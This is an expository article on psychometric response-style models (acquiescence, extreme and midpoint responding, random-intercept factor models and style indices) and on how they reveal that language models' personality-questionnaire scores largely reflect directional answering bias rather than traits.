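# Response-style latent variable models applied to language model survey data

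## Content and style in a questionnaire answer

Response-style models are statistical models that divide a questionnaire answer into content, the part that depends on what the question says, and style, the part that comes from habits in using the answer scale. Some people agree with almost any statement, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some usually choose them. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, built the models because such habits distort the scores of human test takers.

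Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, either to describe a model's "personality" or to use the model in place of human survey respondents. Both uses assume that the scores come mostly from content. A few studies, most of them from 2026, have tested that assumption with the psychometricians' methods or closely related ones.

### Items, keys and scores

A rating-scale questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, that all have the same ordered answer options. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of such items, has a 50-item sample questionnaire. Respondents rate how accurately each item describes them, from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"), with 3 as neutral. Other questionnaires ask for agreement instead of accuracy, but the scale works the same way, so "agreeing" can mean choosing the upper end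 of either scale.

The 50 items measure five traits, with ten items each. A trait is the disposition that a set of items is meant to measure, such as extraversion. Five of the extraversion items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreeing with them indicates more extraversion (e.g. "Start conversations"). The other five are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them indicates less (e.g. "Have little to say"). Questionnaires that researchers have given to language models have the same design. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), for example, the conscientiousness items include both "Is systematic, likes to keep things in order" and "Tends to be disorganized".

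A high number means opposite things on the two kinds of item, so adding up the raw answers would make no sense. The IPIP scoring rule therefore recodes the answers to reverse-keyed items, so that "Very Inaccurate" counts as 5 and "Very Accurate" as 1. On a five-point scale, this recoding replaces each answer x with 6 − x, as described in *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for analysing questionnaires. The scale score is the sum of the ten answers after recoding, and it runs from 10 to 50, with 30 as neutral.

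Now take a respondent who answers 4 to everything without regard to the items. On the five forward-keyed extraversion items alone, this respondent averages 4 out of 5 and looks like an outgoing person. On the full scale the five reverse-keyed answers turn into 2s, the average falls to 3, and the respondent looks neutral. The other four scales of the questionnaire have less even keying, and the same fifty 4s produce a whole profile:

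| Scale | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Score if every answer is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Intellect/Imagination | 7 | 3 | 34 |

Every difference between the rows comes from the scoring key, although a reader of these scores would see someone rather imaginative and a little anxious. The 30 for extraversion does not show average sociability, although a person of average sociability would get it too. The respondent agreed with both the item about starting conversations and the item about having little to say, and recoding hides that contradiction in an unremarkable total. Finding the habit of agreeing requires looking at the answers before they are recoded.

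### Putting the questionnaire to a language model

A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a language model has to choose how to present the items. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for such experiments, distinguishes three arrangements. In single-item presentation, each item opens a new conversation, so no earlier answer can influence a later one. In sequential presentation, the items follow one another within a conversation. In battery presentation, one prompt contains all the items and the model answers them in a single response.

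Kreutner and colleagues had models imitate 7,530 participants in an American election survey who rated their feelings toward social groups from 0 to 100. For Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, the answers of simulated subgroups were about 8 percent closer to those of the real subgroups with a battery than with single items. One of the smaller models did best with single items.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of getting a choice on a scale from a model. Some take the probabilities of the answer options directly from the first token. Others restrict the output to the valid options, with or without written reasoning first, or have the model write down a probability for every option. In the rest, the model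 answers in its own words and then classifies that text in a second step. When the model writes an answer, the software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If a researcher sets the "temperature" of this draw to zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether the answers stayed the same when the labels or the order of the options changed. They measured agreement between versions with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, it was 0.74 when the output had to be one of the valid options and 0.27 when answers were taken from first-token probabilities. An apparent habit of a model may therefore result from the method used to get its answers.

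The order of the answer options is a particular concern. Kreutner and colleagues report from their earlier work that the small model Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last. If the last option is "agree strongly", a preference for the last position will look like a tendency to agree. Some researchers guard against this by asking with the options in both orders. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) lists them once from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all" and once in reverse.

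The remaining choice is whether to give the model a persona. Ahnert and colleagues included personas in their prompts, each a short description of a survey participant whose answer the model had to predict. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used none in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They treated each of 56 models in its default state as one respondent, gave it each item in a fresh chat at temperature zero, and told it to reply with only one of the valid answers. They then repeated the test on the open models with earlier items visible, with probabilities in place of written answers, and with the scale reversed.

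### Agreeing, going to extremes, staying in the middle

A response style is a tendency to prefer certain answer categories regardless of the item's content. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) lists eight kinds from the human literature, but most research concerns the tendencies to agree or disagree, to use the endpoints, and to use the midpoint.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. An acquiescent respondent gives a 4 to both "Start conversations" and "Have little to say". A respondent with the opposite tendency would give a 2 to both.

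Extreme responding is a preference for the endpoints of the response scale. Of two equally tidy people, one might answer 5 to "Like order" and 1 to "Leave my belongings around", while the other answers 4 and 2. Over a balanced ten-item scale, the first would score 50 and the second 40, with no difference in the trait. Balanced keying does not remove this gap, because recoding turns the 1s into 5s and the 2s into 4s.

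Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle category, for example a 3 for both "Am relaxed most of the time" and "Get stressed out easily". Someone who is moderately calm may give these answers honestly. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* lists other possibilities: the respondent may be evading the question, may be undecided or indifferent, or may read the category labels differently from other people. The tidy person's 5 and 1 are also ambiguous, since they could reflect a passion for order. A single pair of items cannot settle such cases, because the evidence for a style is the same pattern across many largely unrelated items.

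Response styles distort correlations between scales as well as individual scores. If some people agree with everything, they will score high on any two scales whose items are all forward-keyed, and the scales will correlate even if the traits do not. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas give an example from a study of consumer attitudes by Baumgartner and Steenkamp. Health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which have no obvious connection, correlated at 0.28, but at only 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles. The more plausible correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

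### From noticing styles to modelling them

In the early 1940s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach noticed that some students chose "true" more often than others on true-false tests. Researchers at first took this for a kind of guessing. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, describes the original idea as a tendency to agree with items that people are at a loss to answer. Cronbach's 1950 paper treated such habits mainly as errors to prevent, by changing the form of the test or its instructions, or to correct with a separate score. In 1960, Couch and Keniston instead presented agreeing as a personality variable in its own right and found that "yeasayers" tended to be impulsive and extraverted. Later critics of this line of work objected that the personality measures were themselves rating scales, so response styles could have contaminated both the personality scores and the measure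 of agreeing.

In 1965 Leonard Rorer called response styles a "great myth" and denied that they reflected personality. Later evidence has mostly contradicted him, at least on whether they are stable. Kam, Schermer and colleagues (2013), in *Heritability of Acquiescence Bias and Item Keying Response Style*, cite studies in which people's acquiescence correlated at around 0.6 across four years, and a tendency that stable will not average out as noise.

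The usual remedy, adding reverse-keyed items, cancels acquiescence in the total score but does not correct for extreme responding, and most scales are not balanced anyway. Reversing an item can also make it less flattering, as when "I am careful" becomes "I am careless", and Kam and colleagues point out that people may react to the flattery as well as to the content. A simple alternative is to count agreements or endpoint answers, but if the items share a trait, the count also reflects that trait. Latent variable models offer a way to estimate trait and style at the same time from the same answers.

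A latent variable is a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from the pattern of many answers. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), note that most of the psychological characteristics researchers have looked for in language models are of this kind. Extraversion is one, and so is a tendency to agree. In factor analysis, the oldest family of such models, each item has a loading on the latent variable, a number that tells how strongly the answer moves with it:

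predicted answer = item average + loading × respondent's level of the latent variable

Suppose "Start conversations" has a loading of 0.8 on extraversion. Then someone one unit above average in extraversion should answer it 0.8 points higher than the average respondent. "Have little to say" would have a negative loading, because extraverts disagree with it. Acquiescence raises the raw answers to both items, so a researcher can represent it with a second latent variable that has the same positive loading on every item. The difference between the two patterns of loadings makes it possible to separate trait from style.

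Kam and colleagues averaged the items of a 60-item personality questionnaire in groups of two or three, then fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 1,457 pairs of twins. Personality traits accounted for 33 percent of the variation, acquiescence for 2 percent, and different reactions to favourable and unfavourable items for 6 percent. The remaining 59 percent was unexplained.

Factor analysis treats the answers 1 to 5 as points on a ruler. Item response models drop that assumption and predict the probability of each answer. For an item with only two answers, a common form is

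P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the level at which agreement becomes as likely as disagreement, and a, which plays the part of a loading, sets how steeply the probability rises. With a = 1, a respondent one unit above b agrees with probability 0.73; with a = 2, the probability is 0.88. Models for five-point scales extend the same idea to several categories. Merhof and Meiser (2024), in *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes*, describe a version that splits a rating into smaller decisions, such as whether to agree and then how strongly, so that the trait can drive one decision and a style another.

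These methods were developed for human respondents, whose answers usually reflect the trait more than the style. Language models may differ. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the differences between language models on a personality inventory to a directional bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that language models use the endpoints less than people do. It is therefore unclear whether statistical models designed for human habits fit language models' answers at all, and whether what remains after separating style from trait describes a language model any better than the raw score does.

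## An intercept for agreeing with everything

The usual factor model gives each item one average, or intercept, for all respondents. Respondents who agree with everything break that assumption because their raw answers are too high on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The random-intercept model therefore gives each respondent a shift that moves all their raw answers up or down by the same amount.

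Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, credit the model to Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman, who published it in 2006. Billiet and McClendon had used a very similar one in 2000. In words, it is

raw answer = item intercept + loading × trait + respondent's shift + error

and in symbols, for respondent i and item j,

y_ij = μ_j + λ_j θ_i + b_i + e_ij

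Each item has an intercept μ_j that is the same for all respondents, and each respondent has a shift b_i that the model adds to their predicted answer on every item. Suppose "Start conversations" has an intercept of 3.4 and a loading of 0.8, and "Have little to say" has an intercept of 2.5 and a loading of −0.8. For a respondent one unit above average in extraversion, with a shift of 0.5, the model predicts 3.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 4.7 on the first item and 2.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2 on the second. The respondent's above-average extraversion raises the first prediction and lowers the second, while the shift raises both.

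The model treats respondents' shifts as random draws and estimates only the variance of those draws, so it needs one more parameter than the ordinary factor model. In standard software, a researcher adds a second latent variable, fixes its loading on every item to 1 and leaves its variance free. Loadings of 1 on every item are correct only for raw answers. If the reverse-keyed items have already been recoded, their loadings on the second variable should be −1.

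Two restrictions define the shift. It has the same loading on every item, and it is uncorrelated with the trait. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European attitudes to family and gender, justifies both. The loadings are equal because a style should affect all answers equally, regardless of what the items are about, and with unequal loadings the style factor might pick up some hidden content. The correlation is zero because a habit of agreeing should have nothing to do with a person's opinions about family life.

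These restrictions hold fairly well in human data. Kam and colleagues cite a study in which Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert split a survey into five successive parts and found acquiescence equally strong in each. They also cite Billiet and McClendon's finding that the style factor correlated at 0.90 with a simple count of agreements. The extra parameter can greatly improve a model's fit. When Nieto and colleagues analysed the answers of 329 Chilean students to a balanced conscientiousness scale, adding the random intercept lowered the RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, from 0.159 to 0.081.

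However, a good fit does not show what caused the shift. Nieto and colleagues simulated acquiescent respondents, careless respondents who misread the reverse-keyed items, and respondents who had trouble judging statements that contradicted their view of themselves. The random intercept accounted for all three kinds of data about equally well. "Directional bias" is therefore a safer name for the shift than "acquiescence", at least until its cause is known.

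### Why the scale needs items in both directions

The model has to divide what a respondent's answers have in common into trait and shift, neither of which is observed. The model can separate them because they produce different patterns in the covariances between items. A covariance measures how much two answers rise and fall together across respondents.

Take the simplest case, in which forward-keyed items have a loading of +1 and reverse-keyed items a loading of −1. Write σ²_θ for the variance of the trait and σ²_b for the variance of the shift. Intercepts are constants and errors are unrelated to each other, so neither contributes to a covariance between two different items. What remains is:

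- two forward-keyed items: Cov(θ + b, θ + b) = σ²_θ + σ²_b
- two reverse-keyed items: Cov(−θ + b, −θ + b) = σ²_θ + σ²_b
- one of each: Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ²_b − σ²_θ

These are two different equations with two unknowns. Half the sum of the same-keyed and opposite-keyed covariances is the shift variance, and half their difference is the trait variance. Here are two invented populations:

| | Population A | Population B |
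|---|---|---|
| Trait variance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shift variance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Covariance of two same-keyed items | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of two opposite-keyed items | −0.3 | +0.3 |

People in population A differ mostly in the trait, and people in population B differ mostly in how much they agree with everything. If a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, the covariance between items is 0.5 in both populations, so a researcher can't tell them apart. The usual reliability statistics don't help either, because the items are equally consistent in both. A researcher can distinguish the populations with a pair of opposite-keyed items, because people who agree with one item tend to disagree with the other in population A but tend to agree with both in population B.

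*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, which applies the model to a German questionnaire, notes that the method makes sense only for scales with reverse-coded items. Software can still produce separate estimates of the trait and the shift for a scale with only forward-keyed items if those items differ in how strongly they load on the trait, because the trait then affects some items more than others while the shift affects all of them equally. But the separation would depend entirely on those differences in strength, and a slight error in the model could move variance between the trait and the shift.

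### From two averages to a trait and a bias

The equation that Meyer and colleagues use for language models is a special case of the random-intercept model:

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The loadings are thus fixed at +1 and −1, and every item has the midpoint as its intercept, so there are no item parameters to estimate. This is a strong simplification, but each trait in the study's personality questionnaire has 60 items, so free loadings would outnumber the language models in the study.

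With many items the errors average out, and a respondent's mean raw answers to the two kinds of item become

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives two estimates for each respondent:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

For example, a respondent might average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items of a five-point scale, where the midpoint is 3. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and the bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. This respondent is slightly above the midpoint on the trait and has a strong tendency to agree. The forward-keyed items alone would have given a score of 4.2, while the reverse-keyed items alone, after recoding, would have given 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, which is below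 the midpoint.

The average of 4.2 and 2.6 is 3.4, the same as the trait estimate, because the trait estimate equals the ordinary score after recoding when a scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The model also estimates the bias of 0.8, which the ordinary score discards.

These estimates describe one respondent at a time. To find out what makes respondents differ from each other, Meyer and colleagues correlate the forward means with the reverse means across all respondents. If the respondents differ only in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is −1. If they differ only in bias, both means rise together and the correlation is +1. In between, leaving item noise aside, the correlation is

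ρ = (σ²_b − σ²_θ) / (σ²_b + σ²_θ)

and solving this for the style share, the fraction of the variance between respondents that comes from bias, gives

π_b = σ²_b / (σ²_θ + σ²_b) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of zero means that trait and bias contribute equally. In population A above, the correlation is −0.6 and the style share is 20 percent. In population B, the correlation is +0.6 and the style share is 80 percent.

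Item noise pulls the correlation towards zero and the style share towards 50 percent, which makes humans and language models look more alike than they are. The effect shrinks as the number of items grows. If each answer in population B also contained noise with a variance of 1, the estimated style share would be 71 percent with five items of each kind and 78 percent with 30. Meyer and colleagues had at least 24 items of each kind for every trait and consider the effect negligible.

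### 56 language models and 20,993 people

The questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality inventory from the same public-domain pool as the 50-item one. It measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and between 40 and 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Neuroticism, for example, has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. For comparison, Meyer and colleagues used an archive of answers from 20,993 people.

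Of the 56 language models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried to include nearly every model of this size on the sharing platform Hugging Face that used the standard text-generating design and was trained to follow instructions. The other ten were proprietary: three Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and one model each from Google and xAI. The researchers gave the proprietary models the personality test on April 15, 2026.

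The correlations between forward and reverse means had opposite signs in the two populations:

| Trait | 56 language models (95% interval) | Without five constant responders | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 (0.58 to 0.83) | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 (0.45 to 0.77) | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 (0.69 to 0.88) | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 (0.42 to 0.75) | +0.55 | −0.69 |
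| Neuroticism | +0.68 (0.51 to 0.80) | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Language models that agreed more with the neurotic statements also tended to agree more with the calm ones, whereas people who agreed with the neurotic statements tended to disagree with the calm ones. From these correlations, the formula gives a style share for neuroticism of (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84 percent in language models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9 percent in people. Across all five traits, it gives the ranges mentioned earlier, 81 to 90 percent in language models and 9 to 16 percent in people.

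The study reports no intervals for the style shares, but applying the formula to the endpoints of the correlations' intervals gives them. For agreeableness, the trait with the lowest correlation, the style share in language models ranges from 71 to 88 percent, and even the low end is far above the human figures.

Five of the 56 models (Llama-3.2-1B, gemma-3-1b, SmolLM3-3B, Ministral-8B and TildeOpen-30b) answered all 300 items with the same number. Their forward and reverse means are therefore equal, so the trait estimate is exactly 3 and everything else counts as bias. These models arguably did not take the test at all, and a few such points can raise a correlation substantially. The result is weaker without them but still holds, with correlations between +0.55 and +0.74 and corresponding style shares of about 78 to 87 percent.

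Meyer and colleagues also plotted individual estimates of trait against bias, which show patterns that the correlations cannot. People spread out along the trait axis and stayed close to zero bias, whereas language models clustered near the midpoint of every trait and spread out along the bias axis. Some models leaned towards agreeing with everything and others towards disagreeing, so the models did not share a general bias towards agreement.

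### Do larger models have less bias?

Among the 46 open models, the bias was only slightly smaller in larger models. It should shrink quickly with size if it were just a weakness of small models. Across the five traits, the correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with 46 models a correlation has to reach about −0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

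The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, but more weakly than the open models' did. Meyer and colleagues treat that result as descriptive because ten models are too few for separate statistical tests.

The proprietary models were about as biased as the median person for agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as biased for openness and extraversion, and in between for neuroticism. But individual people answer with some noise, which inflates an estimate of bias that ignores direction. Meyer and colleagues therefore also compared the models with the average human respondent, whose answers contain almost no noise. Both open and proprietary models were consistently more biased than this average respondent.

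That second comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Averaging thousands of people's answers removes noise, but it also cancels the real biases of those who lean towards agreeing against those of people who lean towards disagreeing, so the average can show almost no bias even if most individuals have some. A fairer test would estimate the noise in each person's answers and subtract only that. Until someone does this, the evidence shows only that the proprietary models of early 2026 had clearly less bias than most open models, and on some traits about as much as an ordinary person.

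### How far to trust the style share

The style share is a ratio, so it can be large either because the bias variance is large or because the trait variance is small. Suppose two populations each have a bias variance of 0.04, but the trait variance is 0.36 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Their style shares are 10 percent and 80 percent, even though people in the second population are no more prone to agreeing than people in the first. The contrast between language models and people could in principle arise this way, because the models are very alike in the trait.

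In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. They also compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The results suggested that this further training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. If developers all push their models towards the same friendly and even-tempered profile, trait variance will shrink and response style will account for a larger share of the variance in scores.

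This cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias is also larger in many models than in people. The proprietary models were at or above the human median on every trait, and the open models had even more bias. Both parts of the ratio seem to contribute, but one cannot tell from the style share alone how much each does. Papers that report the style share should also report the two variances separately.

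#### Biases that all models share

Variance measures only differences between models. If every model had a bias of exactly 0.8, like the respondent above, the bias variance and the style share would both be zero, even though every model would be agreeing with nearly everything. The shared bias would show up in the average answer instead.

A second study from the same research group makes the division explicit. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness, morality and how exciting they are. Each model rated each word five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. For word i, model j and repetition k, they split a rating into five parts:

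y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

The first term is the overall average. The term τ_i is the part of the word's rating that the models share, β_j is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, ι_ij is the model's deviation specific to that word, and ε_ijk is the variation between repetitions. The β_j term corresponds to the shift in the random-intercept model. If all ten models rated every word one point too high, the overall average would rise by one point and the β_j would not change.

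(The paper's term for τ_i is "Trait", which is confusing here. It describes the words, on which the models agree, whereas a personality trait describes how one respondent differs from another.)

The questionnaire study measures bias from the midpoint of the scale, not from the average model, so a shift shared by all the models would show up in the average bias estimate. But item wording also affects that average. If most items are easy to agree with, whether forward-keyed or reverse-keyed, every model's bias estimate goes up, and the models' answers alone can't show whether the models or the items are responsible. Comparing the average model with the average person on the same items would help. The models' estimates fall on both sides of zero, which is evidence against a large shared shift, but there could easily be a small one.

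The word ratings also show that models differ in more than how much they agree, despite the high style share. On average, individual models' reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance, ranging from 4.8 percent for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0 percent for whether it seems masculine or feminine. These reactions were consistent enough that a model's own deviations on thirteen of the qualities predicted its deviations on the fourteenth better than other models' deviations did. Models can thus differ in how they respond to content in ways that don't correspond to a human personality trait. A questionnaire built around such traits would miss these differences or count them as noise.

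#### Items of unequal strength

Fixing all loadings at +1 and −1 assumes that the trait affects answers to reverse-keyed items as strongly as answers to forward-keyed ones. Suppose the effect on reverse-keyed items is only 60 percent as strong. A respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and no bias then has a forward mean of 4.5 and a reverse mean of 3 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.1. The formulas give this respondent a trait estimate of 4.2 and a bias of 0.3. An unbiased respondent with a trait level of 1.5 gets a bias of −0.3. The unequal loadings would make some unbiased respondents seem biased toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing.

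The style share can also be overestimated. In population A, where bias causes 20 percent of the variance, the estimate would rise to 30 percent if reverse-keyed items responded to the trait at 60 percent strength. If they did not respond to it at all, the estimate would be 72 percent.

The same arithmetic limits how much this could explain in language models. If reverse-keyed items contained no information about any model's traits, the correlation would equal the square root of the true style share. The observed correlations of 0.61 to 0.81 would then imply true shares of 37 to 66 percent, still several times the human figures. Trait differences could account for all of the positive correlation only if models read reverse-keyed items as if they were forward-keyed, for example by overlooking the word "not". When Meyer and colleagues checked for this by leaving out all reverse-keyed items that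 contain a negation, the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08.

The general random-intercept model avoids part of this problem because it estimates each item's loading on the trait. It still assumes that the shift affects all items equally, but that assumption seems to matter less. Savalei and Falk's *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias* compared a model with this assumption to two alternatives and to no correction. According to Nieto and colleagues, the paper found that the model recovered the trait loadings well even when the style's true loadings were unequal. The general model needs enough data, though, and in simulations it sometimes failed to reach a solution when the scale was short and the bias small.

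#### The ends of the scale

An additive shift cannot move answers past the end of the scale. A respondent with a trait level of 4.8 and a bias of 0.8 should have a forward mean of 5.6, but the scale ends at 5. The reverse mean is 2.0, as the model predicts. From 5 and 2.0, the formulas produce a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0.5, so the trait estimate is too close to the midpoint and the bias estimate is too close to zero. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* makes a related argument that, in tests of emotional intelligence, items with very low or very high average ratings have skewed answer distributions, so acquiescence cannot be expected to move all items equally.

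For language models, the limit matters most when the bias is large. On a five-point scale, the trait estimate's distance from the midpoint and the size of the bias cannot add up to more than 2. A model that answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2, so its trait estimate must be exactly 3. A model with a bias of 1.5 must have a trait estimate between 2.5 and 3.5. Trait estimates therefore cluster around the midpoint partly because strongly biased models have little or no room on the scale to show a trait. This does not make their scores valid measures of personality, but a trait estimate near 3 is weak evidence that such a model lacks the trait. The two estimates also cannot be fully independent near the ends of the scale, although the statistical model assumes that trait and bias are independent.

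#### Relatives in the sample

The intervals in the table above treat the 56 models as independent respondents, but many of the models are related. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B count as two respondents because they were trained separately, even though they come from the same developer and generation. The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested belong to only 49 families. If models in a family share biases, a panel of 56 contains less information than 56 independent respondents would, and the largest families have the most influence on the result.

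For neuroticism, the correlation of +0.68 has an interval from 0.51 to 0.80. If the 56 models carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 0.34 to 0.86 by a rough calculation. The lower end would correspond to a style share of 67 percent. Similarity within model families therefore makes the exact figure less certain, but the difference from humans would remain.

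Models from the same provider may also resemble each other less than one would expect. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one dimension that explained 47.1 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores. It partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about inner experience. Scores on this dimension ran from about −10 to 8, and models from one provider sometimes differed widely. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini-2.5-Pro −7.54. This dimension is not directional bias, however, so the number of independent respondents in the panel remains unknown. An analysis that kept only one model per family, or that estimated family differences as a separate source of variance, would come closer to settling that number.

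## Style indices counted over many items

The style share compares respondents with each other, so it misses any habit they all share. A style index, which is a count or average over many items, can find such habits. One example is the share of answers at the ends of the scale. A style index needs no statistical model, and a researcher can calculate it for a single respondent and compare it with the same figure for people.

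Suppose someone answers ten statements on a five-point scale with 4, 4, 3, 5, 2, 4, 3, 4, 1 and 4. Four indices describe these answers:

- Net agreement is the share of agreeing answers minus the share of disagreeing ones, here 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. Some researchers use the average distance from the midpoint instead, which is 0.4 points.
- The endpoint share is the share of 1s and 5s, here 20 percent.
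- The midpoint share is the share of 3s, also 20 percent.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the respondent's own answers, here 1.1 points. It is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 2 for someone who gives half 1s and half 5s.

Recoding does not change the endpoint and midpoint shares, but net agreement and spread must be calculated from the raw answers. The indices also overlap. Each additional midpoint answer leaves one fewer answer that could be an endpoint and usually reduces the spread, so few endpoint answers, many midpoint answers and a small spread are closer to one finding than to three.

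### Why the items should be unrelated

When all the items measure the same trait, a style index counted over them also reflects that trait. A very outgoing person may honestly answer ten extraversion items with only 1s and 5s, and her high endpoint share would then make her look like an extreme responder. If the ten items covered ten different topics, her sociability would affect only one of her answers.

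Style researchers therefore prefer heterogeneous items, meaning items on unrelated topics. Greenleaf's *Measuring Extreme Response Style* (1992) proposes that, for an accurate endpoint share, the items should be uncorrelated and should attract equal proportions of extreme answers. The second condition matters because an item on which almost everyone or almost no one chooses an endpoint cannot distinguish respondents.

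A short calculation shows how much correlation can cost. If a respondent chooses an endpoint with probability p on each of k items, and the choices are independent, the endpoint share has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / k)

For p = 0.27 and k = 68 independent items, the standard error of the index is 5.4 percentage points, so a respondent whose true rate is 27 percent will usually score between 16 and 38 percent. If shared content makes the endpoint choices correlate at r = 0.1 among people who have the same style, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r = 7.7, and the 68 items give only as much information about style as about nine independent ones.

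In their 2001 study of consumers, Baumgartner and Steenkamp calculated their indices over a large and varied set of items. Many researchers don't have such a set, so they count over the items that measure the trait. De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten cautioned about these ad hoc measures in 2010. Using them can lead to overcorrection. In a sample where most people are above the midpoint on a trait, the share of endpoint answers on that trait's items rises with the trait, so a researcher who adjusts the trait scores for this "style" removes real differences between people.

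Weijters and colleagues treat the counts as imperfect indicators of a latent style. They divide a large set of unrelated items into groups and calculate each index in each group. With three groups, the three endpoint shares become indicators of one latent variable, extreme responding, much as three questionnaire items can be indicators of extraversion. The model allows the errors of different indices from the same group to correlate, because a single 5 counts both as an agreeing answer and as an endpoint.

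Correlating endpoint shares across the three groups of items shows whether a count reflects a stable habit. If the shares from each pair of groups correlate at 0.6, the average of all three has a reliability of 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.82. If they hardly correlate, the count mostly reflects which items are in the group.

### One quantity under three names

Studies of language models have mostly measured agreement using trait items keyed in both directions. Three of the published measures are the same quantity in different units.

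Write F for a respondent's mean raw answer to forward-keyed items and R for the mean raw answer to reverse-keyed items, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The bias estimate that Meyer and colleagues use is

b = (F + R)/2 − 3

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define an "agree bias". They recode the reverse-keyed answers and subtract their mean from the forward mean:

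a = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6 = 2b

The balanced acquiescence index, which comes from cross-national survey research, first rescales every raw answer x to (x − 1)/4, so that it runs from 0 to 1. It then averages the two means and subtracts one half:

[(F − 1)/4 + (R − 1)/4]/2 − 1/2 = (F + R − 6)/8 = b/4

For the respondent with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.4, the three measures give:

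| Measure | Value | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Agree bias | 1.6 | −4 to 4 |
| Bias estimate | 0.8 | −2 to 2 |
| Balanced acquiescence index | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Sühr and colleagues published the first of these comparisons with people, using models that are now old. They gave the 50-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 without personas and compared the results with the answers of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The average agree bias was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. In the units of the bias estimate, the models' values are 0.3 and 0.75 points on the five-point scale.

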